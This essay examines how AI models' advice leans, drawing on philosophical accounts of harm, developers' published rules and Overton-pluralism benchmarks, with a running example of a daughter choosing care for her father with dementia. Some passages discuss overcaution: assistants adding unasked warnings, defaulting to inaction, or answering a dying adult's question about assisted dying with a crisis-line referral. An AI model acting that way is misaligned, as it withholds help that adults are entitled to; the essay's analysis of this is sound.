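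Human advisers lean too, often more than the assistant does, but their biases partly cancel out. If 10,000 counsellors advised the same million families, and each leaned about 5 points in a random direction, their average lean would be around 5 ÷ √10,000, or 0.05 points. That would change the outcome for about 500 families. The assistant leans only a fifth as much as a typical counsellor but has twenty times the effect, because it leans the same way every time. Real counsellors share training and culture, so their biases cancel less than this. Competing assistants may also lean in different directions, as they do on Buddhism. But about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, according to an OpenAI figure cited by Chen and colleagues.

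Tilts of this size are also hard to detect. If families were otherwise split evenly, an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of finding a 1-point difference. Almost every experiment on AI influence is far smaller. When researchers find no effect, they have usually ruled out a tilt large enough to matter to an individual, but there could still be a smaller one that would matter to a country.

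Nobody yet knows whether small effects add up over time. Daniel Karell, senior author on the history study, told Yale University that the effects "could compound" for frequent users, but his experiment tested a single session. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people became slightly more inclined to take a chatbot's advice over repeated sessions. The eight-week experiment suggests the opposite, at least for a subject that people rarely discuss.

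No study has yet followed people who asked an AI about a parent's care, a marriage or their faith, and recorded what they did over the following years. Nor has anyone measured the effect of what AI advice omits, such as whether religious users pray less or see their priest less often after years of advice that rarely mentions religion. Developers could study users' later choices by randomly varying the order of the options for those who agree to take part and asking them a year later what they chose, though they would also need to ask the rest of the family.

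## Whose idea of harm does an AI apply?

An assistant that adds a warning, softens a sentence or refuses a request is usually applying a judgment about what counts as harm. The chatbot in Chen and colleagues' hospital experiment warned patients about most drugs but hardly any diagnostic tests, as if side effects were harmful and needless scans weren't. Needless scans can also hurt people, through false alarms and unnecessary treatment.

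Philosophers don't agree on what harm is. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with something more coherent.

### Four accounts of harm

The most popular account of harm is the counterfactual one, which says that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This account has trouble with two kinds of case, and *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates both with examples about golf clubs.

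In the first case, known as preemption, Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the account implies that Alice didn't harm him. In the second case, Alice thinks about giving Bob some clubs and decides not to. He would have been better off with them, so the account implies that she harmed him, even though she only failed to benefit him.

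Both problems arise in family decisions. If the daughter moves her father into a care home a week before her brother would have done it, she doesn't harm her father under the counterfactual account, however much he hates the place. The same account implies that if he would have been happiest in her house, she harms him by not inviting him to live with her, even if she never owed him an invitation.

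On the temporal account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they were before. This gives the right answer in both golf cases, since Bob had clubs before the theft but had none to begin with in the case of the missing gift. But suppose a nurse secretly withholds a drug that would have restored a patient's speech. The patient is no worse off than before, so on this account he hasn't been harmed. The account is also awkward to apply to dementia. The father will probably be worse off next year wherever he lives, so comparing him with how he is today doesn't help his daughter choose.

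Non-comparative accounts don't use a baseline. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman holds that you harm someone if you cause them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. This handles some cases of preemption well. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack caused his death, so on Harman's account it harmed him. Richens and colleagues object that we can harm people without putting them in a bad state. If someone wins the lottery and a thief takes half the money, the winner is still rich, but the thief has surely harmed them.

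Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, gave a fourth account in *Harm to Others* (1984). To work out which acts the criminal law may forbid, he defined harm as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them by violating their rights. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback but isn't wronged. Consent usually removes the wrong too, so a boxer isn't wronged by a fair punch.

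Beckers and colleagues give an example that is hard to reconcile with this account. A doctor prescribes a suitable drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The doctor violates nobody's rights but clearly harms the patient. Feinberg could reply that the criminal law should not punish this doctor, and he accepted that "harm" has a broader everyday sense. But an adviser has to warn people about allergic reactions whether or not anyone is at fault. And to apply Feinberg's account to the father, an assistant would first have to decide what he has a right to expect from his children, which is much of what the family disagrees about.

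### Worse off by what measure?

All four accounts also need a theory of well-being, because they refer to people being badly off, worse off or having interests. There are three main kinds of theory. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain matter in the end. Desire theorists think people's lives go well when they get what they want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good even for people who don't want or enjoy them.

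Suppose the daughter moves her father into a care home. He is as calm there as he would have been at home, and he no longer remembers that he wanted to die in his own house.

| Account of harm | If only his feelings count | If his lifelong wish counts |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | No harm. He would have felt the same at home | Harm. At home, he would have got his wish |
| Temporal | No harm. He feels as he did before | Harm. Before the move, he was on course to get his wish |
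| Non-comparative | No harm. He isn't in distress | Harm only if a thwarted wish is a bad state in itself |
| Feinberg's | No harm. Nothing has set back his interests | Harm if he had a right to have the wish respected |

In this case, the theory of well-being matters more than the account of harm. Someone who thinks only feelings count toward well-being will find no harm in any row.

The other two theories leave more room for argument. Desire theorists have to say whether the wishes he had at sixty count as much as the ones he has today, and whether getting something you want is good for you if you never find out. In Derek Parfit's well-known example, you meet a stranger on a train and hope they recover from an illness. If the stranger recovers years later and you never hear about it, it's hard to believe that your life has gone better. An objective list might favour the care home if it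 includes safety and company, or his house if it includes independence.

### A wish he no longer remembers

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a harder version of the father's case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished a person's experiential interests, in how life feels from the inside, from their critical interests, in living well by their own convictions. Critical interests might include raising their children well, keeping their faith, or dying in a way that fits how they lived.

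His example was Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her described her as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin imagined that years earlier, when she was well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He thought that her doctors should respect it, for roughly these reasons:

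1. Autonomy is valuable because it lets people shape their lives by their own convictions and character.
2. A person with severe dementia can't do this any more, so their present preferences don't have the authority of an autonomous choice.
3. Margo made her earlier decision when she could still shape her life, and she has never made another that could replace it.
4. Her critical interests survive even though she has forgotten them, so a longer life of the kind she dreaded can be bad for her even if she enjoys it.

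Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take life a day at a time and have no overall plan for their lives that dementia could spoil. People also sign these documents knowing little about what dementia will be like. A patient who is still competent can learn more and change her mind, but Margo can't. And if most of her memories and character have gone, some theories of personal identity imply that the woman who signed the document isn't the one who would die because of it. Dresser thought that doctors and the law should protect the patient as she is now, and Margo was enjoying her life.

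The main disagreement is whether convictions that someone can no longer hold can still affect how well their life goes. Dresser's point about ignorance is strong, but it would have much less force if the father had nursed his own wife through dementia before he said what he wanted. The argument from identity seems to prove too much, because if the father isn't the man who made the wish, it's unclear why that man's pension should pay for his care.

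Someone who agrees with Dresser about Margo could still reject the care home. Following Margo's instructions would mean letting a happy woman die, while following the father's wish might only mean paying more and accepting some risk of a fall. His dementia is also moderate, and Dworkin's argument was about people who have lost the capacity for autonomy. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, even when they can't work out how to act on their values. If the father still says he wants to be at home, that may be more than a passing mood, and Dworkin and Dresser would both have a reason to take it seriously.

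An assistant can take a side here with one short remark. If it tells her "He'll settle in and won't remember," it treats his present feelings as all that matters, and if it says "You'd be letting him down," it assumes she still has some duty to honor his old wish. It could instead tell her that he probably won't feel the loss, and that people disagree about whether a loss he doesn't feel is bad for him.

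### Harm as a formula

Engineers who want a machine to avoid harm need something that it can calculate. Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual account but compare what happened with a chosen default action, which doesn't have to be "do nothing". If we know how the default would have turned out, their definition comes to this:

harm = max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))

*U* is the person's utility, a number that measures how well off they are by their own preferences. If the default would have been worse, the harm is zero rather than negative. If we don't know what would have happened, we average the shortfall over the possibilities.

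Their example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients shows why harm can't go below zero. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% live. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also live. But half of the people treatment 2 kills would have survived without it. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0.1 for treatment 2 and 0 for treatment 1. If harm could go negative, the lives each treatment saves would cancel out this difference.

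Richens and colleagues then let a machine choose the action with the highest value of *U* − *λh*, where *h* is the harm and *λ* is how much extra it should count. The treatments tie at *λ* = 0, but treatment 1 wins at any higher value, and they report that doctors prefer treatments like it. But a consequentialist might see no reason to care whether a patient died from the drug or from the disease, and would set *λ* to 0. Whoever picks *λ* takes a position on whether doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it.

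Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. In their definition, an act harms someone if two things are true:

- The person ends up below the default utility.
- The act, as opposed to some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one.

Their test for causation handles preemption by holding some facts fixed. Batman was already dead, so the cannonball didn't kill him. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him and take away the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

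The default utility determines when failing to benefit someone counts as harm. In one example, Batman decides not to tip a waiter. An American waiter depends on tips and almost always gets one, so the default is a tip, and Batman harms him by leaving nothing. If Batman did the same where waiters don't expect tips, he would harm nobody.

Now suppose the father's utility would be 0.4 alone in his house, 0.6 in a care home, 0.7 in his daughter's house and 0.8 in his own house with a carer. (These numbers are invented, and they already assume a theory of well-being.) She chooses the care home. With Richens and colleagues' formula, the harm depends on the default:

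| Default action | Utility under the default | Harm of choosing the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone in his house | 0.4 | 0 |
| Choose a care home, as his doctor advised | 0.6 | 0 |
| Take him into her house | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Pay for a carer in his house, as he wished | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The same thing happens with Beckers and colleagues' definition, even though the father's utility is 0.6 in both of the following cases. If the default utility is 0.5, which might represent being safe and reasonably comfortable, she hasn't harmed him, because he is above the default. If the default is 0.75, because she once promised him something better than a care home, she has harmed him, because he is below the default and a carer would have put him above it.

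Whether the care home counts as a harm also depends on which options are considered. If she can't afford a carer or take him in, the care home is the best she can do, and neither default utility makes it a harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute in which a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its designers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, the driver. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence and doing nothing. Since doing nothing would have been worse, the car harmed Bob but didn't "strictly" harm him. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved. If he is right, adding that option to the model means the car did strictly harm him. An adviser who leaves out an option can hide a harm in the same way.

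Choosing the default is a moral choice because it depends on what people owe each other. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that Alice has no ethical obligation to give Bob her golf clubs, so she doesn't harm him by keeping them. If she were a clerk in a golf shop and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand over the clubs. We therefore have to know what Alice owes Bob before we can calculate the harm. For the same reason, the daughter can't use the formula to find out what she owes her father.

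Neither paper offers a general rule for choosing a default. Beckers and colleagues call this flexibility a feature, and they use it to explain why people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending their life. Both papers help people see exactly where they disagree, but a developer who built one of these formulas into an assistant would still have to choose the defaults.

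Choosing a default is a moral choice, and so is choosing whether to measure an act's direct effect or its total effect. The formula can be used to measure either. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who takes \$1 from Bob, and so prevents a better thief from taking \$2, with someone who shoots Bob painlessly because a torturer is about to kill him slowly. The two cases have the same causal structure and the same numbers. Yet most people would probably say that the thief harmed Bob, and at least some philosophers say that the shooter didn't. Richens and colleagues conclude that we are asking about the direct effect of the act in the first case and about its total effect in the second.

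When an assistant is only giving advice, it can often avoid the word "harm". It could tell the daughter that her father would probably be better off in a care home than living alone, but worse off there than with a carer. She can then choose her own default for the comparison. This doesn't work for refusals, because an assistant can't partly refuse a request while the user makes up her mind. Its developer therefore has to decide in advance what it will refuse.

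### What the developers' rules count as harm

OpenAI sets its limits in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimization. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that harm minimization means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

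The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier lists the harms that its models must never facilitate, including genocide, torture, human trafficking, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse, persecution and mass surveillance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them philosophically and practically similar, so the older list is probably still a good guide.

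Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. It reserves absolute rules, called hard constraints, for a short list of very serious cases, such as giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. Elsewhere, it wants Claude to use judgement. *Claude's constitution* grants that clear rules are more predictable and make models harder to manipulate into behaving badly, but argues that rules written in advance often don't cover what comes up.

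The two companies weigh harms differently. OpenAI's 2025 Spec ranks instructions by authority, and no user or developer can override the "root" rules at the top. Most of these rules are prohibitions, and when two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. Inaction is then a default action in Richens and colleagues' sense, and consequentialists will dislike it for the same reason they dislike the preference for inaction Cheung and colleagues found in models.

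Anthropic's constitution lists factors for Claude to weigh, including how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect, and how much Claude's help adds to what is already freely available. Claude should also consider whether it would be a direct or a distant cause of the harm, and whether the only people at risk have consented.

The constitution includes elements of most of the accounts of harm. Asking what is freely available is counterfactual reasoning, which on its own would excuse Alice for stealing clubs that Eve was about to steal. Asking about direct causes guards against that. The question about consent could have come from Feinberg. This mixture seems sensible, since each account fails in some cases, but the constitution doesn't fix how much each factor should count. When the factors conflict, the answer depends on judgement that Claude learned in training.

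OpenAI's new value of "care" includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America. As the tipping example shows, norms can set the default. An assistant that followed local norms about ageing parents might treat a care home as an ordinary choice in one country and a failure of duty in another. This may be the right way to fit in with local expectations, but it favours the view of family that is already dominant in each country.

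Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude's constitution tells it to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. OpenAI's 2025 Spec also aims to maximise users' autonomy where that is safe. It says the assistant should point out imminent dangers, such as a gas leak or unsteady scaffolding, without judging people or telling them how to solve the problem.

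But OpenAI's Spec also names instructions for self-harm as an example of a harmful request. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company extended its self-harm guidance to delusions and mania in October 2025. Under this guidance, models should acknowledge how a person feels without reinforcing beliefs that are inaccurate or could hurt them. Two months later, OpenAI added stricter principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which models should step in early when there is a credible risk and encourage teenagers to involve a parent or another trusted adult.

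Few people would object to most of this, because a user in a crisis may not be choosing freely and a teenager may not see the danger. The hard cases involve adults who have thought their decision through. A dying woman might ask how assisted dying, which is legal where she lives, compares with hospice care. An assistant that responds by referring her to a crisis line treats her death as a harm, which is what supporters and opponents of assisted dying disagree about.

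Rules about consent also don't help much in the father's case. His daughter is asking, but he bears most of the risk. He may not be able to consent now, and what he said before he was ill suggests he wouldn't want to live in the care home. Dworkin and Dresser disagreed about whether that counts as a refusal, so an assistant that applies a consent rule still has to decide.

### The harms nearly everyone recognises

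A natural objection is that philosophers exaggerate the problem. The American philosopher Bernard Gert argued in *Common Morality* (2004) that all rational people want to avoid the same basic harms (death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure) unless they have an adequate reason not to. A martyr needs a reason to accept death, and a patient needs one to accept a painful operation, but nobody needs a reason to avoid a harm such as a broken hip.

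Gert seems right about this, and his list covers much of what an assistant has to do. A hedonist, a Confucian and a Catholic would all want it to tell the daughter that her father has been leaving the gas on. They would also agree with nearly everything on the developers' lists of forbidden harms. A developer that relies on this shared core is still applying values, but it isn't favouring any of the views held in the daughter's family.

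People disagree about harm in several ways, some of which Gert accepted. Rational people can rank the basic harms differently, so they may disagree about whether it is better to risk a fatal fall or live behind a locked door. People also disagree about whose harms count, as they do over embryos and animals. And many believe in harms that aren't on the list, such as dishonour, a broken promise that nobody remembers, or damage to the soul. A devout Catholic might think it far worse for a father to die without the last rites than to die in pain.

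Mowshowitz's main new criticism of OpenAI's revised Spec is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Examples from the shared core will always have this problem, because if every reasonable view leads to the same verdict, a model can learn the verdict without learning how to weigh one harm against another.

The daughter's choice involves two of Gert's harms. Her father might break his hip at home, and in many care homes he couldn't go out alone. Any list of risks that an assistant gives her should include both. If it puts the broken hip under "safety" and the restriction on going out under "facilities", it has ranked them for her.

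## Which moral positions are reasonable enough to present?

An assistant that gives the daughter four views about where her father should live leaves out many others. Some families think the eldest son should decide. A few people think that parents who didn't save for old age have no claim on anyone. No answer can include every view, so an assistant needs a test for which ones to present as serious options, even if its developer never wrote one down.

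Philosophers, teachers and encyclopaedia editors have proposed several tests. Three questions show how they differ:

- Euthanasia: may a doctor end the life of a dying patient who asks to die?
- Slavery: is it ever right to own another person?
- Obedience: must a wife obey her husband?

Most people would want an assistant to treat the first question as open and the second as closed. They disagree about how it should treat the third, which makes that question the most useful of the three.

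Presenting a view as a serious option is different from describing it. A student who asks how Aristotle defended slavery should get his argument. Widmer (2026), in *Addressing controversial ideas in philosophy class*, argues that discomfort with such ideas is a good starting point for studying them critically. The tests matter when someone is deciding what to think or do.

### Rawls: fair terms and the burdens of judgement

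In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls calls people reasonable if they meet two conditions. They offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do too. They also accept the "burdens of judgement", the reasons sincere, capable people go on disagreeing, so they don't use state power to impose their own philosophy or religion.

Rawls lists several of these burdens. The evidence may be complicated or conflicting. People can agree on what is relevant but weigh it differently. Moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and people's experiences affect how they apply them. There are often good reasons on both sides, and no society has room for every value. Rawls calls the lasting disagreement that results "reasonable pluralism".

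Euthanasia fits this description well, so both sides pass Rawls's test. In 1997 Rawls and five other philosophers asked the US Supreme Court to recognise a right to assisted suicide, but his test doesn't make their opponents unreasonable. Slavery fails the first condition, because a slaveholder doesn't offer slaves fair terms.

Whether it is reasonable to believe that wives should obey their husbands depends on what the believer wants. A couple may believe that God wants the wife to obey, while accepting that she can leave and that other couples may live differently. Rawls thought the state shouldn't forbid a traditional division of labour that people adopt voluntarily for religious reasons, so this couple's view can count as reasonable. A man who wants the law to make wives obey isn't offering women fair terms, so his view doesn't.

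Critics object that this test builds liberalism into the word "reasonable". By "fair", Rawls means fair between free and equal citizens, so people who think that men and women have different standing count as unreasonable whatever their arguments. The second condition also excludes some tolerant people. The philosopher Leif Wenar pointed out in 1995 that many religions teach that their truth is plain to anyone with a clear mind and an open heart. A believer who accepts this might never want to force anyone to convert, but would blame other people's disagreement on pride or inattention rather than the burdens of judgement.

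The charge seems right, and it is more serious for an assistant than for Rawls. He wanted to know whose objections a law's defenders have to answer. If an assistant used both conditions to decide whose views a Catholic daughter hears, it might leave out her priest's. It would do better to use only the first condition, which is enough to rule out defenses of slavery.

### Hand: what reason allows

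Michael Hand, a British philosopher of education, argues that teachers should treat a question as open only if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. This "epistemic criterion" goes back to the philosopher Robert Dearden.

In *Reading Task*, Aldridge (2026) explains why Hand rejects two alternative criteria for treating a question as open. The "behavioural" criterion treats a question as open whenever people disagree about it, which would make it an open question whether the Earth is round. The "political" criterion treats a moral question as open if the state's basic values don't settle it. Hand thinks this confuses teaching with coercion. The state shouldn't force anyone to eat vegetables, but a school can still teach children that they should eat them.

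*Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards* (Hand, 2019) sorts moral standards into justified, unjustified and controversial. The justified standards include bans on killing, stealing and lying, and duties to treat people fairly, keep promises and help those in need. Hand argues that people need rules like these to keep cooperating and avoid conflict, because they are roughly equal in power, have limited sympathy for one another and compete for scarce resources.

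This argument settles the question of slavery, but less firmly than one might expect, because a much stronger group may not need a weaker group's cooperation. Matthew Clayton and David Stevens object that arguments of this kind protect vulnerable people poorly. Hand replies that there are selfish and generous reasons to protect them, and that other arguments may support the same standards.

Euthanasia is probably an open question on Hand's test, because people can accept the ban on killing and still disagree about whether it covers a dying patient who asks to die. The daughter has a similar problem. Hand's list includes keeping promises, but it doesn't specify whether a promise lapses when her father forgets it.

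Whether wives should obey their husbands is a much harder case. Hand thinks that reasonable people disagree about many religious claims. If it is reasonable to believe that the Bible is the word of God, it seems reasonable to believe that wives should submit to their husbands, because the letter to the Ephesians tells them to. But in 2007, Hand examined three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, found none of them rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should teach that such acts are acceptable. Many people who disagree with him rely on scripture, so he can't think that citing scripture is enough to make a moral view reasonable. *Moral education in the community of inquiry* also lists the Catholic Church's ban on masturbation as an unjustified standard.

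So a lot depends on who applies the test. Sowey and Lockrobin, who run philosophy classes for children, warn that teachers may mistake controversial standards for settled ones. In *Directing moral inquiry* (2020), Hand rejects the objection that telling the two apart is too demanding for teachers. But a developer who sorts standards badly misleads everyone who uses its assistant, while a teacher who does so misleads one class, whose pupils will have other teachers.

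Hand also has to explain why anyone should follow his criterion. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, finds two arguments in his work and rejects both:

- If teachers stay neutral on a question that the evidence settles, pupils will learn that evidence doesn't settle questions. Tillson replies that pupils may simply assume that the teacher wants them to work out the answer.
- If the evidence doesn't settle a question, teachers can only persuade pupils by non-rational means, which is indoctrination. Tillson replies that teachers can give good reasons for a view even if those reasons aren't decisive.

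Tillson keeps the criterion only for "momentous" claims, such as "smoking causes cancer," where being wrong has serious consequences. This limit also makes sense for an assistant, which should be strictest about what it treats as open when a mistake could badly hurt the person asking.

### Popularity and expert opinion

An assistant could choose which views to present by counting how many people hold them, rather than by judging the arguments. For example, it could include any view that at least one person in ten holds. This rule gives the right answer on slavery today because nearly everyone agrees that slavery is wrong, but it would have given the wrong answer in South Carolina in 1850, at least if only free people were counted.

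If an assistant judges views on obedience in marriage by how many people hold them, its answer depends on which countries it counts. In a 2013 Pew Research Center report, large majorities of Muslims in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia said that a wife must always obey her husband. If the assistant used local opinion, a Malaysian woman who doubted this might hear little support for her doubts, although she probably needs it more than a woman in Sweden does.

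Asking people what they expect an answer to include has similar problems. In Wingate and colleagues' survey, many people expected religion to come up in a discussion of the age of the universe. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy defend a different test for classrooms, under which live political disputes count as open even if one side is irrational. Their reason is that pupils will have to take part in those disputes as citizens. That is a good reason to teach a debate, but it doesn't justify telling a patient that both sides are plausible.

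Experts are a better guide to facts than to moral questions. The philosopher Neil Levy defines "bad beliefs" as those that contradict settled expert opinion, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism, and thinks people who can't assess the evidence themselves should defer to experts. But it isn't clear who the experts are on whether a wife should obey her husband. A panel of conservative theologians and a panel of psychologists would give different answers, so the choice of panel largely determines the answer.

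Wikipedia's rule of due weight is a version of the expert test. It requires articles to represent every significant view found in reliable sources, in proportion to its prominence in those sources. A view's popularity with the public doesn't count, so the article on the Earth needn't mention people who think it is flat. This works well for an encyclopaedia, but some moral views are much more common in people's lives than in published sources. For example, a woman who looks after her father because she thinks daughters should is unlikely to write a journal article about it.

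| Test | Euthanasia | Slavery | A wife's obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls's two conditions | Open | Closed | Open if voluntary, closed if the law enforces it |
| Hand's criterion | Probably open | Closed | Depends on what scripture can justify |
| Any disagreement at all | Open | Open, as a few people still defend it | Open |
| Popularity | Open in most countries | Closed now, open in some places in 1850 | Depends on the country |
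| Expert opinion or due weight | Open | Closed | Depends on the experts or sources |

### Overton pluralism

AI researchers have proposed a test that combines evidence with popularity. In politics, the "Overton window" is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, adapted the idea to AI with these definitions:

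- A correct answer is one that someone can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with.
- A reasonable answer is one with suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or one that large parts of the population would agree with. Developers may add other limits, such as safety.
- The Overton window *W*(*x*) is the set of all reasonable answers to a question *x*.

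"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" calls a response to a question *x* Overton-pluralistic if it includes every reasonable answer, a set it labels *W*(*x*). An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population agrees with it. These criteria can conflict. Many Americans believe that God created humans in their present form, so this answer is reasonable by popularity, even though the evidence conclusively contradicts it. The definitions don't explain which criterion should take priority.

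Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a score. They chose 60 questions, 15 about politics and 45 about personal values, including whether children should look after their parents in old age and whether women should mostly be homemakers. Each of 1,208 Americans answered three questions in their own words. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their perspective, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

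The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group gives it an average rating of at least 4. The score for one question is:

coverage = number of viewpoints covered ÷ number of viewpoints in *W*(*x*)

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. A weighted version weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it. For example, the gun control question produced six viewpoints. An answer that covers only support for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) gets 2/6, or 0.33, on the unweighted score and 0.66 on the weighted one.

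The eight models averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.42 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. The most representative answers from all eight models combined covered only 69% of the viewpoints. The weighted average was 0.48. A model that covered only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. The rankings depended heavily on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the political questions but last on the personal ones by the weighted score.

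The benchmark never tests whether a view is reasonable, so these low scores don't show that the models left out most reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues suggested collecting people's answers and then filtering out the unreasonable ones, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues kept them all. About 60 people answered each question, and the method divided them into as many as 19 groups, so some "viewpoints" belonged to one person. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 2 of 13 viewpoints, for a score of 0.15, but 82% of participants held those two. How good this answer was depends on whether the other 11 were reasonable enough to include.

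The scoring is also stricter than the definition behind it, which counts a viewpoint as covered if most people who hold it feel represented. If six people in a group of ten rate an answer 5 and four rate it 1, most of them feel represented, but the average is 3.4, so the viewpoint doesn't count as covered.

Models score much higher on an easier test. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) adapted the measure to medical dilemmas by checking whether an answer mentioned the values that favoured each of two choices, and the models averaged 0.86. But an answer can mention a value in half a sentence without satisfying anyone who holds it.

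Poole-Dayan and colleagues scored newer models by having Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, and Gemini 3 Pro came last with 0.19. These scores deserve little trust. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between predicted and human results, but they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time and kept them for the other seven. Ranking the original eight models by their predicted scores alone gives a correlation of about 0.26 with the human ranking, mostly because Gemini's predictions put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first instead of seventh. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to cover more viewpoints, but it also uses an AI judge to grade them on the benchmark.

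All the participants were American, so the window reflects only American views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found no suitable study that measured this kind of coverage for particular countries or subgroups. A model could therefore score well while leaving out, for example, most of the views Indian daughters hold about their duties to their fathers.

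### False balance, false consensus and space

A test for inclusion can fail by creating false balance, which presents a view as having more support than it does, or false consensus, which presents an open question as settled. News coverage of global warming has shown false balance. In 2004, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff reported that just over half of a sample of American newspaper articles on the subject gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although scientists largely agreed that humans were contributing. Hand's opponents would say that he wants schools to present a false consensus on sexual ethics.

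An assistant can make both mistakes in one answer. It might treat the risk of pressure on disabled patients as a matter of opinion, although researchers can study it, and then assume that a person's life is theirs to end, which many religious people deny.

How serious either mistake is depends on who is asking. If the assistant adds a weak view to the daughter's answer, she wastes a minute reading it. If a woman asks whether she must obey a husband who hits her, a paragraph defending obedience for the sake of balance could put her in danger.

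After choosing the views, the assistant has to decide how much space to give each. If it gives them equal space, the balance depends on how it counts them. Suppose an answer on euthanasia gives one paragraph to patients' right to choose, and one each to the sanctity of life, pressure on disabled people and the proper role of doctors. Opponents get three paragraphs out of four, but they would get half the space if the assistant counted by conclusion. Dividing space in proportion to support avoids this problem, but it can leave too little room to explain a less popular view. In a 300-word answer on gun control, the mixed position would get about 15 words.

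It seems better to give the case for each view as much space as it needs and to report the view's support separately, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest. The daughter could then read a good explanation of a rare view and know that it is rare. Unfamiliar views would often need more words than familiar ones, so counting words is a poor way to check this kind of fairness.

Covering more views may not make an assistant look more neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that people tended to see models with higher coverage as more politically slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. But this result is based on only seven models, and a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

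### The regress

Every test so far has reasonable-looking critics, which leads to a regress:

1. To be neutral between reasonable views, an assistant needs a test of reasonableness.
2. People disagree about which test is right.
3. To be neutral in that disagreement, it needs a second test for which tests are reasonable.
4. People disagree about the second test too.

At some point, the assistant has to rely on a test that it hasn't justified neutrally.

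A test that meets its own standard would stop the regress, but Hand's might not. Tillson seems to have rejected both of Hand's arguments without going against reason, which would make the test controversial by its own standard. Hand still defends it against critics in *Revisited* (2026). In *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (2023), Tillson makes a similar charge against liberals who limit teaching to what "politically reasonable" citizens can accept. He argues that their position either has absurd consequences or undermines itself in avoiding them.

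The test is also too easy to pass. The philosopher David Estlund pointed out in 1998 that a sect could define "reasonable people" as its own members, who would all accept the definition. He concluded that liberals can't just say that reasonable people accept their test but have to claim that it is true, which means taking a side.

In *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, Gregory (2014) thinks that because scholars disagree about how to frame the debate over same-sex marriage, students should examine that dispute themselves. This could work well in a seminar, but the daughter has to find her father somewhere to live, and she didn't ask for a discussion of what makes a view reasonable.

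A developer could instead state its test openly. The assistant might write, "I've included views that many people hold and that don't deny anyone equal standing." That one sentence lets the user see what kind of view is missing. An open test is easier to challenge than a hidden one, though it still isn't neutral, and someone whose view fails it will feel no better for knowing why.

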